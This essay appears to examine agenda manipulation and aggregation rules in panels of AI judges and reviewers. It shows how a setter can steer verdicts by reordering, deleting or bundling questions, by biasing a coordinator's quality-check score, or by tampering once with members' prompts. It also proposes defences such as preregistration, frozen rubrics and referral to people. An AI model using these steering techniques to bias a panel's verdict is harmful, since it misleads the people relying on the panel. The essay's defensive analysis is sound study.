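Casella's students did not know one another's preferences. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy made preferences public and found that the order of proposals mattered a great deal. In their committees of three, each proposal gave one member six points and took two points from each of the other two. Purely selfish members would reject every proposal, but many students supported an early one, hoping that others would support theirs later.

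When a chair set the order and everyone could see individual votes, members supported a proposal that lost them points 75 percent of the time if it came first and 28 percent if it came last. The pattern was weaker when votes were secret, at 45 and 20 percent. Chairs put their own proposal first in 61 percent of cases across the open and secret ballots.

A chair who sets the order of unrelated questions should therefore have little influence over a panel of AI models if the members answer separately and cannot see one another's votes. If they vote in a shared conversation, they could trade favours as the students did, although neither experiment tested AI models. List's model shows that when the questions are connected and the panel uses a sequential rule, the order can decide the verdict even if no one trades favours.

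### A second way to influence the panel

Members can still be manipulated when the agenda is protected. Anesi and Yu (2025) prove in *No Way Out* that, in a broad class of committees, immunity to agenda manipulation guarantees that another kind of manipulation benefits the manipulator. In their model, a committee chooses a policy in every period and learns only about the policy it has just tried. An outside group wants the committee to choose policy 1 as often as possible and can force that choice once.

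Suppose the committee, left alone, would choose policy 2 first and then policy 1 twice. If the group forces policy 1 in the first period, the members learn about policy 1 earlier. They may be disappointed and turn to policy 3, leaving the group with one period of policy 1 instead of two.

This cannot happen if the committee is immune to agenda manipulation. Immunity requires that, whatever the members have learned, one policy beats every other in a direct vote. Policy 2 did so at the start, and opinions have changed only about policy 1, so policy 2 still beats every policy except perhaps policy 1. The second choice must then be policy 1 or policy 2. If it is policy 2, the committee has tried the same two policies as it would have without interference, and it chooses policy 1 in the third period as before. Either way, the group gets policy 1 at least twice.

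In the theorem, immunity means that no other agenda would have changed the result. Freezing an agenda only prevents anyone from using another one, so the theorem does not imply that freezing an agenda invites capture. The theorem is relevant to a panel that repeatedly chooses, for example, which coding tool a company uses, and revises its opinion of a tool only after using it. Someone who can tamper with the members' prompts once may then benefit for a long time, however carefully the team protects the list of questions. The theorem does not cover a panel that judges separate cases and learns nothing between them.

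### Coordinators that choose the next question

Many AI systems are deliberately designed without an agenda fixed in advance. A coordinating model that reads the answers so far and picks the next question has the same freedom as the agenda setter that Ali and colleagues describe, whether or not it has a reason to abuse that freedom.

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) builds such a coordinator for problems in which each model holds a private clue and the shared evidence points to a wrong answer. After each message, the coordinator measures how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, and whether the message added anything new. It then challenges the leading answer, asks for a clarification, seeks new evidence, or brings in a model that has said little, and it uses a fixed rule to pick the speaker.

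Across 65 problems and 12 language models, the best controller reached the right answer 83 percent of the time on average, compared with 26 percent when the models took turns. On a second set of problems, about group travel, the same controller scored 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for taking turns.

Adaptivity may not explain all of this. The controller directly prompts the models for unshared evidence, which a turn-taking schedule alone does not do. Accuracy stayed high when Babu and colleagues picked at random among the interventions that had passed a quality check.

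That quality check is also a powerful tool for an agenda setter. The system tries each possible intervention on a copy of the discussion, measures how the members' beliefs would change, and replaces the controller's choice if another scores much better. *Consilience* bases the score on how far an intervention reduces uncertainty, disagreement and repetition. If someone changed the score to reward movement toward one answer, the check would select the interventions most likely to move members toward that answer.

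The experiment also suggests a compromise in which a team can fix the rule for choosing questions in advance but let the questions themselves depend on the discussion. The controller that scored 83 percent was a set of fixed thresholds, while controllers that used a language model to choose the intervention averaged 80 percent.

A neutral party needs to write such a rule, because Ali and colleagues show that an agenda setter who can commit to a complete plan of responses does at least as well as one who commits to a fixed sequence. A team can also test the rule for favouritism by swapping the labels of two answers throughout a recorded discussion. A neutral rule should still choose the same intervention. The test is harder to interpret when a language model supplies some of the measurements, because the model's ratings may change with the labels.

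### Criteria written before or after the work

When a panel grades answers against a rubric, whoever writes the rubric can also tailor its criteria to those answers. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), the prompt for the model that drafts a rubric includes the responses that the rubric will grade. The prompt requires clear pass-or-fail criteria and forbids copying from the responses. A model that favours one response could follow both instructions and still list only the things that response does well.

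*Open Rubric System* (2026) fixes part of the agenda by using the same written principles throughout. For each pair of answers, the system derives criteria from the differences between them, without using information about which answer people preferred. The principles constrain the system, but it still selects which differences become criteria.

Both designs respond to a weakness of general checklists. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics people wrote for a specific question helped language-model judges tell good answers from bad ones better than coarser rubrics did. But people can write such a rubric without seeing any answers, so a team can make its rubric specific and still commit to it in advance by freezing it after the question arrives and before any answers do. For a code change, a reviewer can write the criteria from the task description before the developer submits any code.

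Criteria written without seeing any answers may work poorly in practice. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that criteria that seem sensible do not always separate good responses from bad ones or produce stable judgments, and it uses actual responses to select better criteria. A team can select its criteria using old responses, then freeze the rubric before applying it to new ones.

### A preregistered panel

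Scientists have long used preregistration, in which they commit to their hypotheses and methods in writing before they collect data. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) preregistered a test of whether a panel of five models from three companies would improve if they rewrote the rubric clauses on which the judges disagreed most.

Before the main evaluation, they sealed a file containing the rubrics, the judges' settings, the sample of items and the order of the requests. They also recorded its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They extracted the human ratings of the evaluation items only after that, and the judges then answered almost 130,000 requests.

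On a set of news summaries, the rewritten clauses raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to about 0.646, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Because the plan named both measures as main outcomes, Han and Kim could not leave out the second result unnoticed. The plan also counted a rise in agreement only if it was at least 0.05. On a set of conversations the gain was 0.027, which someone who set the threshold afterwards might have presented as a success.

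Their plan changed, and a dated log records how. They replaced one Google model with another after the first failed a formatting check, then discovered that the service delivering the requests had caused the failures. They also relaxed a pass condition after a Claude model produced one tied score. They made both changes before the main evaluation. The log lets readers judge each change, which they couldn't do if the paper listed only the final panel.

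Han and Kim committed to a plan in advance, but they did not fully separate the roles in the study. They registered the plan in their own files rather than with an outside body, and Claude Opus 5.5, the model that rewrote the rubrics, was also one of the five judges.

### Missing questions and shared blind spots

An agenda fixed in advance can fail because it lacks a question. If the checklist covers only tests and security, and a proposed change includes code the company has no licence to use, all the panel members may notice the problem and still have nowhere to report it.

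The earlier calculations allow a rough comparison between the harm that freezing causes and the harm it prevents. For three independent members with a competence of 0.7, contradictory majorities occur in about one case in fifteen, and only then can a setter reverse the decision by deleting or restoring the question of approval. If a question missing from a frozen checklist causes wrong verdicts in more than one case in fifteen, freezing does more harm than this kind of manipulation could. A setter can also manipulate the agenda by bundling or rewording questions, so the real threshold is higher.

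A catch-all question such as "Is there any other serious problem?" helps, but the answers are hard to aggregate. If three models each identify a different problem, all three answer yes, even though no single problem would win a majority. A team can treat a yes as a reason to send the case to a person instead of counting it toward the verdict.

Agendas also go out of date. *Rubricon* (2026) points out that a rubric has to penalise flaws in the work of stronger future models. It also reports that rubrics written by language models can be too shallow to distinguish between strong responses, or can even favour worse ones. A separate party can make such mistakes even if it has no stake in the verdict, and they affect every case until someone revises the agenda.

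The risk of leaving out a question is greatest when the separate party is the same model as the members. A model that does not know about a kind of flaw will leave it off the checklist, and copies of that model are unlikely to notice the omission. *Rubricon* found that models cannot properly judge the rubrics they write, and it relies on outside signals to improve those rubrics. Choosing a model from another company may not be enough, since the two models with the most similar errors in Kohli's panel came from different developers. Past incident reports or a human expert are more likely to supply questions that none of the models would think of.

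### Who chooses the separate party?

One objection is that this arrangement only moves the power to set the agenda to the separate party and whoever appoints it. A developer could ask five outside experts for a checklist each, try every list on the models, and appoint the expert whose list gives the desired result. As with redrawing a random order, each extra try makes that result more likely, so the developer has to name the expert before seeing any drafts.

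One reply is to let the setter choose only from a short menu of permitted agendas. Dietrich's theory allows for such limits, but even a short menu may be unsafe. Suppose the code-review panel uses the premise-based rule, and the menu offers "C alone" and "P, Q and C". The two agendas give different decisions in six of the 64 profiles that three models with consistent judgments can produce, and all six have the pattern of the original example. A program can run this check on any small menu. The team can then remove one of the two agendas or adopt a rule under which they always agree, as these two do under the veto rule.

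Another reply is to allow amendments but publish them, with the reasons, and apply them only to later cases. An author can then fix an outdated checklist without affecting the decision on a change already under review. This is harder when the problem is urgent, since a newly discovered type of security flaw should not have to wait for next month's list. The team could suspend decisions on affected changes until the new agenda takes effect, which would delay those changes without approving or rejecting them.

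Members could also be allowed to propose questions before the vote. In the code example, a model could restore the approval question after a developer had deleted it. Under separate majority votes, the contradiction between the panel's findings and its decision would then show, though under a premise-based rule the panel would still approve the change. Allowing proposals also lets a member with a stake in the outcome act as an agenda setter, for instance by adding trivial conditions to a randomly ordered agenda. Limiting the number of proposals reduces this risk, but someone still has to merge overlapping ones, which is a form of bundling.

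The objection is therefore partly right, since someone always decides what the panel considers. But a setter who writes the agenda for next month's code changes has less power than one who can see the change and the models' answers, because a setter who doesn't know which changes will arrive can't choose questions to get a particular one through. Setting the agenda in advance still allows the setter to make the whole process stricter or more lenient, but anyone who reads the published list of questions can notice and object.

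## What is gained by reporting the result under several aggregation rules?

The rule that combines the answers can decide the verdict even when nobody can change the questions. Reporting the result under several rules shows readers when this has happened. It protects much less against a biased agenda, because every rule uses answers to the same questions. The team also has to name in advance the result it will act on, or whoever reads the report can pick the rule that suits them.

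### One profile, several verdicts

Before the case arrives, the team lists its rules and the details each one needs, such as the premises, the order of the questions and the tie-breaker. The panel then answers every question once, and a program applies each rule to the same profile. The team publishes all the results with the profile. Extra rules need no extra model calls if the panel has voted on everything they use. For the code change, the members have to vote on test coverage (P), security (Q) and approval (C).

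The three models' answers give these results:

| Rule | P | Q | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate majority votes | yes | yes | no (contradiction) |
| Premise-based | yes | yes | yes |
| Conclusion-based | no finding | no finding | no |
| Sequential, C last | yes | yes | yes |
| Sequential, C earlier | yes or no | the opposite of P | no |
| Distance-based | tie | tie | tie |
| Veto | no | no | no |

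The tie comes from counting each model's disagreements with the four consistent sets:

| Set of judgments | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept P, Q and C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Accept only P | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Accept only Q | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Reject all three | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Each model's own set ties for first place. The set that the veto rule chooses comes last.

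The number of rules that approve the change means little, because the team can alter it by listing one more variant of a rule. The name of a rule can also be ambiguous, so a report that says only "premise-based" lets the team choose the premises afterwards. For example, if P, Q and C all count as premises and the approval policy is the conclusion, the panel accepts P and Q but rejects C, and therefore rejects a policy that every member accepts. Dietrich and Mongin (2010) give the same example for a court in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*.

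### What agreement and disagreement mean

*Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice* proves that when approval requires every condition on a list, the premise-based rule approves whenever the conclusion-based rule does. This is because everyone in a majority for the conclusion C also accepts the conditions P and Q, so P and Q have majorities too. The veto rule is stricter than both rules. In a panel with an odd number of members, the sequential and distance-based rules fall between the premise-based and conclusion-based ones. Every rule therefore rejects a change that the premise-based rule rejects, and approves a change that the veto rule approves.

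In such a panel, the premise-based and conclusion-based rules give different verdicts exactly when the separate majority votes contradict each other. A difference therefore shows that the verdict depends on the rule, but not which verdict is right or how strongly the members oppose the result. List describes three members who each reject a different one of three conditions. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the premise-based verdict is approval, although all three members reject the conclusion. The two rules give the same pair of verdicts on the code change, but there one of the three models favours approval. Readers need the profile as well as the verdicts to tell these cases apart.

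Agreement between these two rules shows only that the majority verdicts on this agenda are consistent. An agenda setter can often make them consistent by leaving out the proposition whose verdict would conflict with the others.

### Testing the central bank's agenda

The central bank's chair changed the agenda by replacing "prices will rise" with two propositions, one about growth and one about the link between growth and prices. The table shows what each rule implies about prices under the original agenda, the chair's agenda, and an agenda with all three propositions.

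| Rule | Prices only | Growth and the link | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate majority votes | will not rise | will rise | contradiction |
| Premise-based | will not rise | will rise | will rise |
| Conclusion-based | will not rise | no vote to count | will not rise |
| Sequential | will not rise | will rise | depends on the order |
| Distance-based | will not rise | will rise | three-way tie |

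On the original agenda, all five rules agree that prices will not rise. On the chair's agenda, every rule that gives an answer agrees that they will. A reader who saw only the second column of results would find the verdict reassuringly robust. (The veto rule, with the defaults described earlier, rejects growth and leaves prices open.)

Restoring the missing proposition to the agenda reveals the reversal. The full agenda produces the same pattern of votes as the code example, a pattern Grossi uses in a tutorial to show how the rules diverge. The panel accepts the conclusion under the premise-based rule, rejects it under the conclusion-based rule, and accepts none of the three propositions under a unanimity rule.

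Readers can sometimes work out the models' answers on a proposition that was left off the agenda. If a developer deletes C from the code review, the published profile still shows each model's answers on P and Q. Together with the approval policy, these determine each model's view on C, so anyone can work out that two of the three would reject the change. This is impossible in the central bank case, because Member 2 denies that the economy will grow but accepts that growth would raise prices. Those answers are compatible with either view about prices, so someone has to ask about prices directly.

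A report can also cover several agendas. Suppose a change needs good tests and clearance from either a human reviewer or a security scanner. Model 1 accepts the tests and the reviewer's clearance, model 2 accepts the tests and the scanner's clearance, and model 3 accepts nothing. Under the premise-based rule, the result depends on the grouping:

| Premises | Votes for each | Result |
|---|---|---|
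| Tests; "reviewer or scanner" | 2; 2 | approve |
| Tests; reviewer; scanner | 2; 1; 1 | reject |
| "Tests and reviewer"; "tests and scanner" | 1; 1 | reject |

Under majority voting, voting separately on conditions joined by "and" can only make approval easier, and so can voting on alternatives joined by "or" as a single question. For a policy built from "and" and "or" alone, the most lenient grouping therefore does both, and the strictest does the reverse. A team that reports the results of both groupings shows the full range that regrouping could produce.

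### How often the rules disagree

In the code example, the premise-based and conclusion-based rules disagree whenever there is a discursive dilemma, and List calculated the chance of this for many cases. If each member is equally likely to hold any of the four consistent sets of judgments, the chance is 9.4 percent with three members, 21.6 percent with eleven, and about 25 percent in a very large panel. In the very large panel, P and Q both win majorities a quarter of the time, but C almost never does, because only about a quarter of the members accept both P and Q.

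Small changes in these probabilities matter in large panels. With 1,001 members, the chance of a dilemma rises to 54 percent if each member's chance of accepting both premises rises from 25 to 26 percent and the chance of accepting neither falls by the same amount. If members instead divide almost equally among the three sets of judgments in the code example, the chance of a dilemma is 22 percent with three members and 62 percent with eleven.

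The rules disagree less often when members are more competent. For independent members, and premises that are each true half the time, the figures are:

| Competence | Rules disagree, 3 members (percent) | Rules disagree, 11 members (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 |
| 0.6 | 8.6 | 19.3 |
| 0.7 | 6.6 | 12.4 |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Shared errors are a less welcome reason why the rules disagree less often. If the errors of three members with a competence of 0.7 have a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's first test, the rules disagree in about 2.5 percent of cases, compared with 6.6 percent when errors are uncorrelated. When the members are unanimous, all the rules agree, even if the members share an error, as Kohli's nine models sometimes did.

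*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) makes a similar point about votes on a single question. Adding competent, independent advisers makes the majority more reliable but also makes a split vote more likely. If each adviser is right 70 percent of the time, three advisers split 63 percent of the time and eleven split 98 percent of the time. In the paper's simulations, advisers with correlated errors visibly disagree less than independent advisers would. The paper recommends recording the distribution of votes before combining them, which a published profile does.

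### Voting, consensus and judges in model panels

Experiments with language models often compare voting with protocols in which the panel members discuss the case. Discussion changes both the members' answers and the method of combining them. To separate the two effects, a team has to record the votes before and after the discussion.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) applies two rules to the same independent judgments of other models' reasoning. The union rule keeps every finding that at least one juror reports, and majority voting keeps those that most jurors report. On all four mixed panels, majority voting had the highest precision (the share of reported findings that are correct), but its recall (the share of correct findings that it reports) was only 38 to 63 percent. On two panels of open models, a discussion that ended in consensus had precision 2.6 to 4.1 points higher than the union rule,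 and its recall was similar or better. A security review could include one list of the flaws that at least one member found and another of those that most members found.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared protocols for panels that judge a debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about a scientific or technological development, and three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 decided which claim was right. The researchers prompted some judges with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one, which kept accuracy near 50 percent.

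| Protocol | Final accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 53.8 |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 55.3 |
| Discussion, no consensus required | 50.0 |
| Discussion, consensus required | 44.0 |

Required consensus did significantly worse than the other three protocols, while the two kinds of voting did not differ significantly. Most of the loss occurred in panels where the majority began with the true belief. Their accuracy fell from 92.6 to 81.9 percent during the discussion.

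Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels of seven different models, but did not improve it in panels of seven copies of one model. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found the same pattern in four areas, including peer review and the detection of hidden malicious behaviour by an AI agent. Discussion reduced errors more than combining independent answers did, but only in groups of different models.

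The best protocol may also depend on the task. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, tested groups of Llama 3 models, which are now old. Consensus did better on questions requiring specialist knowledge, while voting and a protocol in which a separate judge wrote the final answer did better on logic problems. If a vote was still tied when the discussion reached its limit, the first agent's answer won. Whoever ordered the agents could therefore influence the result, so a report should state such fallback rules too.

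### The cost of several verdicts

A team has to merge a code change or block it, and a list of conflicting verdicts does not settle which. If the team names no binding rule, people can cite whichever published result they prefer. Because the rules differ only in strictness, a developer who wants changes merged is in effect always using the most lenient rule on the list, and someone who wants to block them is using the strictest.

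One remedy is to name a binding rule before the case arrives and publish the results under the others as checks. For example, if the conclusion-based rule were binding and the premise-based rule were a check, the panel would reject the change, but the report would show that separate majorities had approved the tests and the security. The developer could then ask for a closer look, but could not merge the change by citing the premise-based rule.

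As another remedy, Kornhauser and Sager suggested that the court vote on which method to apply, which Dietrich and Mongin call a "metavote". If members already know their own judgments, they can choose the method by its result. Model 1 would then vote for the premise-based rule and models 2 and 3 for the conclusion-based rule, so the metavote would repeat the two-to-one vote against approval. Members cannot choose the method by its result if they vote on it before they see the case.

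A team can also refer a case to a person when the rules disagree. The table uses the independent members from the earlier accuracy calculations, each with a competence of 0.7. The premise-based rule decides the remaining cases.

| Refer a case when | Referred, 3 members (percent) | Accuracy on the rest (percent) | Referred, 11 members (percent) | Accuracy on the rest (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
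| Never | 0 | 80.7 | 0 | 92.5 |
| The premise-based and conclusion-based rules disagree | 6.6 | 83.0 | 12.4 | 94.9 |
| Either of them disagrees with the veto rule | 21.6 | 87.1 | 25.0 | 95.0 |

Adding a rule never makes disagreement between the rules less likely, but it does not always help. In the three-member panel, adding the veto rule raises accuracy by about four points on the cases that are not referred. In the eleven-member panel, it doubles the number of referrals for almost no gain in accuracy, because the veto rule rejects nearly everything.

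Referring cases on which the rules disagree also misses most mistakes in a small panel. With three members, comparing the premise-based and conclusion-based rules catches only about one in six of the cases the premise-based rule would get wrong. With eleven members, it catches two in five.

### Acting or referring

A panel can refer more of its mistakes if its members also report how confident they are. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, built such a system for multiple-choice questions with ten options. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B) debated each question over four rounds and gave a probability for every option. The system then decided whether to act:

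1. It averages the three models' probabilities for each option.
2. On a separate set of questions with known answers, it finds a cutoff that the correct option's average probability reaches about 95 percent of the time.
3. For a new question, it keeps every option that reaches the cutoff.
4. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it sends them to a person as a shortlist. If none remains, a person reviews the whole question.

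This technique, conformal prediction, guarantees that the options kept include the correct one at least 95 percent of the time on average, even if the models' stated probabilities are inaccurate. The cutoff adapts to the subject, and after the last round it was 26 percent in mathematics but 0.3 percent in law, where the models often gave the correct option a very low probability. In law, the technique kept an average of nearly seven of the ten options.

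Of 4,158 test questions, 586 ended with all three models agreeing on a wrong answer. The system kept more than one option for 81.9 percent of these, and for 31.9 percent of the 3,434 questions on which the models agreed on the right answer. If a person reviewed every unanimous case in which the system kept more than one option, they would review about 39 percent of the unanimous cases. The error rate among the rest would be about 4 percent, compared with 14.6 percent among all unanimous cases. Comparing voting rules could not have caught these errors, because every rule gives the same result when the models agree.

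Wang and colleagues also compared two systems, one that acts as soon as only one option remains and one that stops when the models agree. The accuracy figures cover questions settled before the final round.

| Subject | Referred (percent) | Accuracy when one option remains (percent) | Accuracy when the models agree (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.8 | 94.6 | 94.9 |
| Physics | 12.8 | 95.7 | 90.9 |
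| Engineering | 47.4 | 95.5 | 82.6 |
| Law | 93.8 | 90.0 | 67.9 |

In law, the system refers almost everything to people. In mathematics it refers very little, but it flagged only 11.4 percent of the wrong unanimous answers. A simpler policy, which acts only if the leading option has an average probability of at least 95 percent, performed about as well overall. It flagged 79.4 percent of wrong unanimous answers and 26.8 percent of right ones, but it provides no guarantee and no shortlist.

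The guarantee holds only for a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that stops as soon as one option remains. It also requires new questions to resemble those used to set the cutoff, so an agenda setter can invalidate it by changing the questions. A code-review panel could use the method by treating the four consistent sets of judgments as the options. Any shortlist would then contain only consistent positions, but the team would need past code changes with known answers to set the cutoff.

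### Multiverse analysis

Scientists face a similar problem when they could reasonably analyse the same data in several ways. In a multiverse analysis, they list the defensible options for each decision, run the analysis under every combination and report all the results. *Transect* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, cites the 2016 article by Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel that introduced the method. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) also draws on this work, systematically varying the settings of the language-model judge in Arena-Hard, a chatbot test.

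*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) applies the method to a study of political parties that used language models to classify text. The direction of the effects mostly matched the original study. But one model, Teuken, failed to classify more than half of the texts, and the models failed more often for some parties than for others, so some of the later analyses could not be run. A panel has the same problem when a member often returns no usable answer. The team should report how many answers are missing, because agreement among rules means little if they all rely on the same incomplete set of answers.

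The study also reports two kinds of statistical model separately, because they estimate different quantities. The rules for a panel differ in a similar way. The conclusion-based rule shows whether most members would approve the change, while the premise-based rule shows whether the panel's findings justify approval. Both results can be correct even when they differ, so it would make no sense to average them or count them as votes.

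A multiverse analysis can also vary the question, as in the central bank table, which combines five rules with three agendas, but someone still has to decide which options are defensible. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), which had AI systems analyse the same data in many ways, found that the framing of the task steered the systems' conclusions. It notes that any definition of a reasonable analysis depends on the standards someone chooses, and that AI analysts may share blind spots. A setter who chooses the list of rules and agendas can likewise leave out the combination that would reveal a conflict.
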